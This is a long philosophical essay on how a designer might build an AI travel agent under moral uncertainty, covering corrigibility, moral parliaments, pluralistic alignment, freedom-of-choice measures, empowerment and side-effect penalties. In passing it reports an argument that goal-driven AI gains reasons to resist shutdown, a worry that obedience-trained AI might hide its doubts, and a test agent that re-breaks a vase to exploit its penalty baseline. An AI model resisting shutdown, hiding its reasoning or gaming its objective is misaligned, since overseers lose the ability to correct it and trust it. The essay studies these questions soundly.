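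Carlsmith once thought that idealisation was a fairly safe policy for someone undecided about realism. If there are moral truths and reflection leads to them, we can find them by idealising. If reflection may miss them, idealisation is still our best attempt to find them. And if our idealised attitudes make things valuable, idealisation is right by definition. On this view, the designer could build the agent without taking a side on what moral claims are.

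He later came to see this kind of agnosticism as much less harmless. Discussing the essay, he said that views about the nature of morality keep affecting moral questions themselves, and that "just do your idealisation procedure" isn't a well-defined instruction. The designer would run into both problems when deciding whose wishes to extrapolate and how far. If there are moral truths to find, she has a reason to give more weight to people who are good at finding them, as she would with physicists. If each person's idealised wishes only determine what is valuable for that person, this reason disappears. If more thought brings people closer to the truth, galaxy Joe's strangeness may not count against him at all. But if galaxy Joe is just one of many things Joe could become, Joe may have good reason to stop reflecting much earlier.

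## Leaving the questions to people or to a compromise

The designer needs a theory of reflection if her assistant is to act on what customers would want after long reflection. She could avoid needing one by building an assistant that does what actual people ask, accepts their corrections, and never acts on philosophical views of its own. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, understand what it is doing, and stay in control of it.

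### The case for an obedient assistant

A vegan and a bullfighting enthusiast might both want a travel agent that books whatever they ask for, just as they can hire the same accountant, although they would never agree on a value for *w*. If the public turns against bullfights, customers will stop requesting them, and the agent will stop booking them without anyone reprogramming it. The designer mainly has to make sure that people can keep correcting the agent, and she can leave the rest of ethics to them.

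Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an AI that learns human values would have to do moral philosophy as a human would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means. In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected to an older argument that people must answer many philosophical questions before they build AI, because building it would lock in their answers. He replied that if people stay in control of AI, they can keep thinking about ethics afterwards. He granted that some decisions can't wait, such as how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, and that people may make them badly because they lack philosophical understanding. But he tentatively expected such errors to do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking, however fast AI makes it go by.

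A thought experiment from a related debate shows how little philosophy the AI might need. The AI puts some people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can without breaching the box, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. Only the people in the box survive, so this isn't a serious plan. But the AI could carry it out without knowing whether animals matter, as long as it understood what makes a box secure and what it means to give people control. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, replied that security is hard to define when nobody can foresee a century of new technology. An attacker might find a loophole in the definition and send the people inside a manipulative message.

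More recently, a philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety has defended a similar view. He thinks developers should build corrigible assistants that don't try to impose philosophical views on the world, and that these assistants could then help people with philosophy. An assistant could set out every position on a question, the objections to each, and the replies to those objections, whereas a human philosopher may spend a lifetime on a small part of this. Max Harms would go further and make corrigibility an AI's only goal. According to Wilbin, Harms argues that a goal like making the world good gives an AI reasons to resist being shut down, and that alignment might follow naturally without such goals. Harms says essentially nobody has tested this with benchmarks or training runs.

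### What the designer still has to settle

She first has to choose the agent's *principals*, the people or bodies whose instructions or interests it serves. The customer wants a memorable evening and the firm wants its commission. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is aligned only relative to particular principals, so it can serve one well while failing another. LaCroix separates "shareholders", who build, run, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people. The bull is affected most, but it will count as a stakeholder only if someone decides that animals can be stakeholders.

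Customers and firms can also want different things. In a discussion of his essay *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai warned that if AI systems obey their overseers, the overseers will have tremendous power, which corrupts people in its own way. If the systems obey their users instead, he said, competition will push companies to meet risky demands. One commenter agreed that the overseers' power was a problem but hoped they would keep most of the power, so that ordinary users couldn't do much harm to others. A designer who picks either arrangement takes a position on who should hold power.

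The agent also needs to know what counts as an instruction. A customer who asks for "something traditional" in Seville hasn't said whether that includes a bullfight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI instructed to be helpful could help the student pass by answering or help the student learn by refusing. People's choices don't settle such questions either, because they reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Economists have tried to filter these out, but Edelman and colleagues point out that every filter relies on a judgment about which choices express what a person really cares about.

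Suppose the designer tells the agent to get informed consent before it takes any money. The customer should obviously know the price. He should also know how the bull dies if that fact is important enough to mention, but people who disagree about bulls will disagree about whether it is. The designer could have the agent mention only what this customer would care about, but the agent may have to tell him how the bull dies to find out whether he cares.

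Manipulation raises a similar problem. Christiano suggests asking whether people would want their AI to act to make them value something without their knowledge. His own answer is no, even if the conversation is pleasant. This test rules out secret campaigns, but an honest answer can also change someone's values, and a very persuasive AI may know in advance which honest answer will do so. A critic of the idea argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in one gentle conversation, no list of forbidden behaviour would be complete. Dai adds that even a question from the AI could corrupt the person it consults. *The limits of corrigibility* concludes that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, especially when an AI makes powerful decisions with long-term effects.

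### A customer asks whether to give up meat

Suppose a customer comes home from a bullfight and asks an obedient AI assistant whether he should stop eating meat. The assistant has to respond somehow, but the customer hasn't said what kind of answer he wants.

The agent could decline to take a position, call it a personal decision, and offer advice about protein. It presumably wouldn't say the same if he asked whether to beat his dog, so this policy assumes that eating meat is a different kind of question. The policy also treats his current diet as the neutral baseline. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and that even a bare fact can sound like an endorsement. "Most people eat meat" might have that effect here.

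Or the agent could set out all the reasonable views, which Fisher and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", after Rawls. Rawls left "reasonable" vague, but the agent has to decide whether to include the view that God gave people animals to eat, or the view that killing a chicken is as bad as killing a child. If it gives every view equal space, the person asking may conclude that they are equally well supported. The policy also assumes that reasonable people differ on this question, which someone who compares slaughterhouses to slavery would deny.

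Finally, the agent could ask what he cares about and work out what follows. If he says that he hates cruelty but loves his grandmother's stew, the agent might suggest keeping the stew and giving up factory-farmed chicken. Fisher and colleagues call mirroring each user's own outlook "reflective neutrality". This approach assumes that his values are the right place to start, even if he cares nothing for animals and the agent advises him to carry on as before. Someone who thinks that values depend on the person who holds them can easily accept that assumption, but a moral realist would find it much harder to accept.

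Fisher and colleagues compare such policies on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to different viewpoints, and the user's control. They rate each policy as good on three of these criteria but not on the other two. Refusal is safe, clear and fair, pluralism is useful, fair and good for control, and reflecting the user's outlook is useful, clear and good for control. Small differences in the policies' effects would also add up. If a million customers asked, and 2% gave up meat under one policy but 5% under another, the designer's choice between them would change the diets of 30,000 people.

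### Whether a good philosopher can be completely obedient

Dai doubts that an AI can reason well about philosophy and also be completely aligned with human intentions. Every theory about the nature of values faces serious objections, so a careful thinker should be uncertain which is right. On some of these theories, an AI should not always do what people intend. If there are objective moral truths, it should arguably follow them when they conflict with its instructions. If everyone should value what they would value after reflection, the AI might arrive at values that no human would. An AI that thinks any of these theories might be right can't be sure that it should always do what people intend.

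Dai therefore worries that training an AI to be obedient will distort its philosophical reasoning. The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that view makes obedience easiest to defend. It might express uncertainty about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might hide its doubts. He was still unsure how much weight to give this argument.

Dai's argument shows that the agent can't be certain it should obey, but not that it should disobey. A judge can doubt that a law is just and still apply it. Whether the agent should obey depends on its rule for acting under uncertainty. Take the original bullfight, with 10 extra units of enjoyment for the customer and 30 units of suffering for the bull, and suppose the agent divides its credence between giving the bull no weight and giving it equal weight. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness,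 it will refuse to book once its credence in equal weight passes one third. Under My Favourite Theory, it will keep booking until that credence passes one half. If it instead gives most of its credence to a duty to do as customers ask, it may never refuse.

Belief in moral truths might even support obedience, since an AI that is bad at finding them has good reason to accept correction. Dai replies that people are bad at philosophy too. An AI that became better at it than people would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think were wrong. So this defence of obedience works best for weaker systems, and someone has to judge when an AI has become too capable for it to apply.

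Dai also assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, which he thinks is true now and for the foreseeable future. One commenter proposed dividing the work among different systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, others would plan for people or institutions, and others would simply follow instructions. This seems the best defense of the travel agent, which can book a hotel without any metaethics. But people would still have to decide how much the planning systems should rely on the research, and even the simplest system would have to deal with ethics if someone asked it to "book me something I won't be ashamed of."

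### Why it matters who does the philosophy

Dai thinks obedience may not be enough, even if it is possible. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and lists five ways this might happen. People could solve the problems before they build AI, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into AI. AI could learn such reasoning from people. Humanity could halt technological progress and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or AI systems could obey their users, and enough of those users could care about philosophy to keep the important questions open until someone solves them.

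The obedient travel agent belongs to the last of these plans. Dai expects AI to speed up technology more than moral philosophy, where people can't check their ideas with experiments or proofs. People may gain the power to make their values permanent before they have examined them, and some might do so to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology. They may also have no defence against AI systems that are very good at making bad arguments persuasive. He says countries can probably recover from bad economic policies, but these mistakes might last. In a June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discussed whether the wisdom of the best AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science, and whether a good future requires philosophers to agree or only well-designed institutions.

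In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful that AI can do good philosophy, but accepts that its answers are usually impossible to verify. Christiano thought Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed up different kinds of work. If Christiano is right, people will have time to correct most of their philosophical mistakes, and a designer gives up little by leaving philosophy to them. But if Dai is right, the designer is relying on people who may not finish in time.

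### Fair agreement or moral truth

An agent that leaves these questions to people still needs a way to act when people disagree. Robinson distinguished *political* solutions, which aim at a fair agreement that everyone can accept, from *epistemic* solutions, which aim at the moral truth. Friends who want different restaurants usually need a fair compromise, but if they disagree about whether bulls feel pain, they should try to find out. A disagreement about how much a bull's pain matters could call for either kind of solution.

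Suppose the designer consults 100 people, of whom 70 would set *w* at 0.1 and 30 would set it at 0.9. If she compromised by taking the median, 0.1, the agent would book the bullfight. If she took the mean, 0.34, the agent would book the flamenco show, because 0.34 is just above one third. If she treats the answers as evidence instead, she needs to know how people arrived at them. The answers of 30 people who had studied animals and reached the same conclusion independently might be better evidence than those of 70 people who were repeating what their parents told them, and she might then set *w* close to 0.9.

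Robinson also considers practical grounds for choosing between the two approaches, such as predictability, safety and how readily people would accept the result. These grounds may help a company that wants few complaints. But a compromise that customers readily accept could still be terrible for bulls, and the designer has to judge how much that risk matters.

She could also use a moral parliament, which seeks a compromise between moral theories instead of between people. Nick Bostrom described a version in 2009, drawing on work with Toby Ord, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. If 60 of 100 delegates give animals no weight and 40 give them equal weight, the 60 can win every majority vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide each vote, with each side's chance of winning equal to its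 share of the votes.

Suppose the parliament has to decide on the bullfight and on a dinner that would give the customer 20 extra units of enjoyment and cause 25 units of animal suffering. The 60 delegates value the bullfight at 10 and the dinner at 20. The other 40 subtract the suffering, so they value the bullfight at −20 and the dinner at −5. With a lottery on each booking, the 60 expect to gain 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the 40 expect to lose 0.6 × 25 = 15. If they agree on the flamenco show and the dinner instead, the 60 gain 20 and the 40 lose only 5, so both sides do better than with the lotteries.

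A delegate who believes that animals have rights might refuse to trade one animal's life for another's. The lottery can also favour one side. Dai made this point about bargains between AI systems, and it applies equally to moral theories. Suppose two theories have to share some land. Under the first, every hectare is worth the same, so half the land is as good as an even chance of getting all of it. Under the second, the first few hectares are worth far more than the rest, so getting nothing would be a disaster. If failed talks lead to a lottery, the second theory's delegates will accept a much worse deal to avoid it. The designer would have to choose what happens when talks fail, as well as which theories get seats and how many.

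### Keeping disagreement in the system

Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* try to build systems that represent conflicting values instead of merging them into one. According to LaCroix, merging fails because the set of things all principals value shrinks as their number grows, until only abstractions like fairness and welfare are left, and these are too vague to guide a booking. Training on people's ratings usually aims at their average preference, which hides minority views. Alternatives include "jury learning", which models several evaluators separately, and the "Habermas Machine", which helps groups deliberate. LaCroix doesn't think any technique can settle whose values count, and argues that institutions have to keep negotiating this as systems and societies change. Someone still has to decide who may take part in that political process, and the bull could take part only through a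 representative.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which specify how values are structured but not which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It looks for what each person thinks one should pay attention to when making the choice, rather than recording slogans like "pro-life". A bullfighting enthusiast and a vegan might find that they both care about courage, or about not causing needless fear.

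Edelman and colleagues openly take a stance on what values are and reject "the fiction that preferences are theory-neutral". But their grammar suits some outlooks better than others. One version doesn't count acquiring wealth as a value, because it is only a means to other ends. Another treats a new value as an improvement if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority, as respect might do for honesty and tact. Someone who thinks honesty always comes first would see no need for such a value, and someone who lives by commandments may not think of values as things to pay attention to. The method leaves many object-level questions open by making meta-level commitments.

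Fisher and colleagues add that a market with many differently biased AI systems could be more neutral overall than any one of them, if users know about the biases and have a real choice. They also tested several older models, looking for a plain answer on questions about universal human rights and a range of reasonable views on other political questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views in 68.8% of its answers about human rights, which they scored as too cautious. People who doubt that these rights are universal would have scored those answers the other way, so even a test of neutrality requires deciding which questions are open.

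### Ranking designs by who could accept them

Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is worth approximating because it comes in degrees. One could measure a design's neutrality by counting how many serious views could accept it. Here is how three views might judge the policies for answering the customer who asked about meat.

| View | Decline to answer | Survey the views | Reason from his values |
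|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat is fine | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| People should decide by their own values | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Eating meat is wrong | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Someone who thinks eating meat is fine may dislike a survey that treats it as a moral problem. Someone who thinks it is wrong may accept the survey because it at least presents the case for animals, but may reject advice that lets an indifferent customer carry on as before. People who want the customer to decide for himself think he deserves some help.

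Reasoning from his values ranks above declining to answer, because every view that accepts declining also accepts reasoning from his values, and so does one view that rejects declining. This holds whatever weights the designer gives the views, as long as each gets some. But the survey and reasoning from his values tie at two views each, and she can break the tie either way by dividing the views differently, without changing the policies. If she splits "eating meat is wrong" into a view based on suffering and one based on rights, the survey leads three to two. If she instead splits "eating meat is fine" into a religious view and one based on a social contract, reasoning from his values leads three to two.

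She could avoid this by weighting the views. Weighting them by number of followers would probably help the policies that meat-eaters accept. Weighting them by strength of argument might help the others, but people disagree about which arguments are strong. This is again Robinson's choice between fair agreement and moral truth. Even the comparison that didn't depend on weights could fail if the list of views grew. Someone who thinks machines should never discuss morality with people would accept only the policy of declining, and the designer would have to decide whether that view was serious enough to include. The ranking is more useful for rejecting bad designs than for choosing between good ones. An agent that lied to customers about what happens in slaughterhouses would rank near the bottom on almost any list of views.

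## How to count options, and why every count takes a side

When the designer counted the views that accept a design, the winner depended on how she divided the views. She might do better to count something less like an opinion, such as the options her agent leaves people. An *option set* is the collection of outcomes or courses of action open to someone at a given time. An agent that keeps customers' option sets large seems to help both the bullfight enthusiast and the future vegan, and the designer needn't know which of them a customer will turn out to be. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, calls it "fairly uncontroversial" that more freedom of choice tends to help people get better outcomes. Whether choice is also good in itself is more disputed, but the designer needn't settle that, because she wants the options for what they lead to. Some researchers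 have turned the idea into numerical objectives for AI. The designer does need to know, however, when one option set is larger than another.

### Three conditions that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, laid down three conditions for ranking option sets by the freedom they offer. For a customer travelling from Seville to Córdoba, they amount to this:

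1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. Someone who can only take the train is exactly as free as someone who can only hire a red car.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, never changes how the sets compare.

The ranking must also be transitive, so if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, and B at least as much as set C, then A offers at least as much as C. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that meets all these conditions ranks sets by the number of options in them.

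*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives a short proof. Under the first condition, a green car alone ties with a train alone. Under the third, they still tie when a red car is added to both, so the two cars tie with the red car and the train. Swapping one option at a time in this way turns any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size tie. The second condition ranks the red car and the train above the red car alone, and the third extends this to larger sets, so every added option increases freedom. A larger set therefore offers more freedom than a smaller one, whatever options they contain.

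If every option counts equally, a second hire car that differs only in colour adds as much freedom as a train. The count also rises when options are divided more finely. Spanish bullrings sell seats in the sun and seats in the shade, so an agent that lists them separately counts as offering more freedom than one that lists a single bullfight.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe counting as a "naive principle". Most of the trouble comes from the first condition. Foster relaxes the other two, so that a new option may add no freedom and the ranking has to be preserved only when options are added. If the first condition is kept, only three kinds of ranking are still possible: counting, counting up to some ceiling, and treating all sets as equally free. The first condition implies that a customer whose only bed is in a good hotel has no more freedom than one whose only bed is a bench at the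 station, even though it looks neutral because it ignores how good the options are.

Many people seem to judge freedom by counting options. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the hospitals open to two patients with different insurance plans. They classified 68% as judging freedom by rules that put the number of hospitals first. When they added a hospital very similar to the two already on a list, 73% thought the patient had more freedom, and when they added a clearly different one, 75% did. But only 16% used such rules to judge which patient had the better plan overall. The designer wanted to keep options open to help customers, so her question is closer to the one about the better plan, which few participants answered by counting.

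### Which preferences make an option worth having

Amartya Sen answered Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990). Foster adapts an example from the reply in which one set contains three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another contains three that are bad, awful and dismal. If freedom is measured by counting options, the two sets offer the same amount. Sen thinks the freedom a set offers depends on how its options rank under preferences that people have reason to hold.

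The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), had made a similar point about countries. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights per head. Traffic lights stop drivers several times a day, while many people worship once a week or never. If we only counted restricted acts, Albania might rank as the freer country. Taylor found this absurd because religion matters to people in a way that crossing a junction without stopping does not. He concluded that we can't compare freedoms without some view of which human purposes are significant.

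A defender of counting could reply that a red light only delays a driver, whereas a ban on religion prevents many separate acts of praying, teaching and meeting. That might preserve the verdict on Albania, but it makes the measure of religious freedom depend on how finely one divides acts of worship, just as the result in the bullfight example depended on how the agent listed the seats.

Measuring freedom by Sen's and Taylor's standard requires taking a side in the dispute about bullfighting. An agent that stops offering bullfights reduces its customers' freedom if people have good reason to value bullfighting as an art, but it takes away nothing of value if nobody has reason to want to watch an animal die for entertainment.

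The designer might use customers' actual preferences, but these can adapt to what is available. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and then comes to prefer farming. By a measure based only on the option he now likes best, he has lost nothing. Several theorists therefore use the preferences it would be reasonable for a person to have, but Costella reports that they can't agree on what "reasonable" means. One proposal derives reasonable preferences from the person's own deeper values, which avoids imposing anyone else's, but even the person may not know how the options rank by those values.

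Costella would keep actual preferences and use them to find out whether an option helps someone express what they care about. She assumes that only meaningfully different options can do this. On that test, the second car probably doesn't count as a further option, although the choice of colour could matter to a supporter of Real Betis, the Seville football club that plays in green.

### Tastes that a customer might come to have

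Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose an option set now and pick one option from it later. Someone unsure of her future tastes may want a larger set even though she will use only one option. Let *p*ₛ be the probability that she ends up with taste *s*, and *u*ₛ(*x*) the value of option *x* to her if she does. The value of a set *A* is then

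*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *p*ₛ × (the highest *u*ₛ(*x*) among the options *x* in *A*).

In words, it is the expected value of her best choice. The same idea explains why waiting for information can be worth something.

Suppose the travel agent has to buy one of two passes before the customer arrives. The first admits the customer to a bullfight or a museum, and the second to a flamenco show or a bird reserve. By the time she arrives, she may love spectacle or have come to care about animals.

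| Later taste | Bullfight | Museum | Flamenco show | Bird reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves spectacle | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Cares about animals | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If the probability that she loves spectacle is 0.7, the first pass is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 and the second is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. If the probability is 0.5, the first is worth 6.5 and the second 7.5. The ranking reverses at 0.6, although the options haven't changed and both passes contain two of them. The designer must therefore forecast how many customers will come to care about animals. People who find the arguments for animals convincing will probably expect more converts than people who don't. The agent's own bookings may also affect how many customers come to care, since a customer who has been to several bullfights may be less likely to start worrying about the bull.

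The ranking also depends on the values. If we keep the 0.7 but double every value in the second row, on the grounds that people who care about animals have more at stake, the first pass is worth 8.8 and the second 9.6, so the ranking reverses again. Watching which passes customers choose for themselves wouldn't settle who is right. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that earlier models in Kreps's tradition can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be, because both have the same effect on the choice of a set.

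Counting also relies on a forecast, though an implicit one. Foster shows that this kind of model recommends counting under one particular forecast, in which every possible order of preference is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With a red car, a green car and a train, any single option is then worth 2 on average, any pair 2.67, and all three 3. The two cars are worth as much as a car and a train only because the forecast assumes something hardly anyone believes about travellers, that they are as likely to rank the train between the two cars as to rank it last.

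Foster's own rule doesn't use probabilities. One set offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good under every taste the person might have. The rule can't rank the two passes, since each is better under one taste. But it ranks a pass for the bullfight and the bird reserve above one for the museum and the flamenco show, because the first offers 10 against 6 to the lover of spectacle and 9 against 6 to the customer who cares about animals. This ranking holds whatever the probabilities of those two tastes. If the designer added a third possible taste, for a quiet evening among paintings, the rule could no longer rank these passes, so the result depends on which tastes the designer decides to include.

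### Physical size, variety and lists

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter tried to measure freedom without evaluating options. He proposed measuring the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, taking into account how likely other people are to prevent them. He thinks freedom as such has value, partly because we can't tell in advance which particular freedoms will matter. That makes his proposal attractive to a designer who is unsure about animals.

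She would still have to believe that physical extent is the right thing to want more of. Signing a marriage register moves a pen a few centimetres, while walking around an empty car park moves the whole body several hundred metres. Carter could say that the signature makes many later actions possible, but someone would have to predict them. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique of his view, argues that the view can't properly explain our judgments about freedom and variety, and that this failure casts serious doubt on physical measures in general.

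*A Theory of Diversity* (Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, 2002) measures variety directly by giving each attribute a weight. A set's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has. If being a car and being a train each have a weight of 4, and each car colour has a weight of 0.1, then adding a green car to a red one increases diversity by 0.1, while adding a train increases it by 4. This gives the expected answer about cars because whoever set the weights already thought that colour hardly mattered. The weights are harder to set for the bullfight, which may be the only event on a list of concerts and flamenco shows at which an animal dies. If that attribute has a positive weight, the killing itself makes the list more diverse. A weight of zero would remove this effect, but the designer would need a reason for choosing it.

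Capability lists specify the freedoms that matter most. Martha Nussbaum's has ten entries, including health, play, and being able to live with concern for animals and plants. Supporters of bullfighting could cite play and opponents could cite concern for animals, so the list doesn't settle what the agent should do when entries conflict. Even when entries don't conflict, combining them into a single score requires weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to create, combines health, education and income, so it implies how much extra schooling makes up for a shorter life. Sen declined to fix a complete list and wanted public discussion to settle it, so a designer who followed him would again face the problems of leaving questions to people.

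Van Hees and Wissenburg (1999), in *Freedom and Opportunity*, argue that measures of this kind differ because the people who propose them have different moral standards for the quality of options, not because they understand freedom differently. That seems right for measures of variety and capabilities. Carter's measure sets no such standard, but that also means the designer can't use it to judge whether her customers are better off with more of what it measures.

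### When one set contains another

A refundable ticket at the same price as a non-refundable one lets the customer do everything the other ticket does, and also cancel. Most measures rank it at least as high. Counting options ranks it higher, and so does Nehring and Puppe's measure if the chance to cancel adds an attribute with positive weight. Kreps's formula never ranks it lower, whatever the customer's possible tastes and their probabilities, because the best choice from a set can't get worse when the set grows. A designer could therefore prefer the refundable ticket without deciding what customers ought to want.

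Extra options can still do harm. When Ferreira and colleagues added a very bad hospital to a list of two good ones, 55% of people thought the patient had more freedom, but 28% thought the plan had become worse and only 25% thought it was better. Some of those who thought it was worse may have feared that the patient would choose the bad hospital by mistake. Foster notes that larger sets help only if the person controls the choice. If a mortal enemy picked from the set, every addition would make things worse or make no difference. A travel agent that sometimes misreads its instructions falls somewhere between these two cases.

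Comparing the options on a long list also takes time and effort, and a customer who faces 300 excursions may give up or pick the first. The agent could sort them for her, but it would have to choose the order, and whatever it puts on the first page will sell best.

Some people want fewer options so that they can keep a commitment. A customer who has sworn off bullfights but finds them hard to resist might pay extra for a tour that never goes near the ring. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to allow for people like her. The philosopher Nicolas Côté asks whether two people with the same list of options have the same freedom. In an example reported in *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), Weak-Willed Willy and Resolute Regina can each spend their evenings on job applications, logic problems,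 essays or drinks with friends. Côté argues that options can be accessible to different degrees. On that view, a designer has to judge how weak a customer's will is before deciding what options the customer has.

All these exceptions concern the person who chooses. The comparison is harder when others are affected, because an option for one may take options from another. Adding a bullfight to the list gives customers one more option but leaves the bull with no future options. If only customers' options count, the change is a gain. If the bull's count too, neither outcome includes all the options in the other, so the designer has to decide how much the bull's options matter.

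Even among customers, the simple case, where one set of options contains the other, is uncommon. Refundable tickets usually cost more, so the buyer gives up whatever else the money would have bought. Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, and in 39% of the possible pairs one set contains the other. With ten options this falls to 11%, and with twenty to 0.6%. Real choices aren't random pairs of sets, and a designer can look for changes that add an option and remove none, such as a free cancellation period that hardly affects the hotel. But she will often face pairs that she can't rank this way. An agreed order of preference would help a great deal. Foster reports that with five options ranked from best to worst, a rule that considers both the number of options and the quality of the best one leaves only about 10% of pairs unranked, compared with 61% when checking only whether one set contains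 the other. To use that rule, though, she would need to know where the bullfight ranks.

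## AI objectives that preserve options

To protect people's options, the travel agent needs a numerical measure of them that it can calculate from its model of the world. AI researchers have proposed several such measures since 2005, hoping that a machine could keep options open without knowing what anyone wanted to do with them.

### Counting what an agent can bring about

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment* in 2005 as a motive for animals and robots that have no particular task. To explain the idea, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures preparedness as the capacity of a communication channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

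*E* = max *MI*(*A*; *S*).

*MI*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between the actions *A* and the later sensor readings *S*, which is the number of bits of information the actions provide about the readings. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so *E* is 3 bits for a customer who could bring about any of eight different evenings. If results are uncertain, a standard algorithm finds the maximum by repeatedly shifting probability towards the more informative actions.

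In a predictable world, then, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as a count of options does. Seats in the sun and in the shade count separately only if the sensor can tell them apart. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a universal measure, but they also note that designers have several choices in how to apply it, and that these choices can affect the result. One choice is how many steps to look ahead, and another is the sensor. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future an agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers where the customer is but not whether the bull is alive, empowerment gives the bull's survival no weight.

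Empowerment can also reward useless influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. The second lets her reach any one of four goals she might have. She can choose a goal at any of the three steps or never choose, so she can produce only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, and she would reach none of her goals.

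### Penalties for closing off options

A designer can also let an agent pursue its task and subtract a penalty when it closes options off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the present state of the world with a *baseline* state. If the world has *n* possible states, the penalty is

*d* = (1/*n*) Σₛ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0).

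*R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *s* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *s*, falls with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. The agent computes it by recording which states lead to which and updating the shortest route between every pair. Earlier penalties depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

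The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would make the starting state unreachable. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it leaves the sushi alone. But when it is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoids both problems, but doing nothing can itself cause harm. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

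Suppose a bullfight will go ahead whether or not the customer has a seat. If the agent uses the starting state as its baseline, the bull's death is a loss and the agent has a reason to stop the fight, but if the baseline is what would have happened anyway, buying the ticket closes off nothing for the bull. An opponent of bullfighting might welcome the agent's attempt to stop the fight, while a supporter would call it interference, as Krakovna and colleagues do when the agent takes the sushi. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli point out in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that each baseline carries an assumption about how the world is set up to serve the right objective. The starting state is a sensible baseline if things were in good order when the agent arrived, and inaction is sensible if things would have gone well without the agent. People who disagree about bullfighting will disagree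 about whether either condition holds in Seville.

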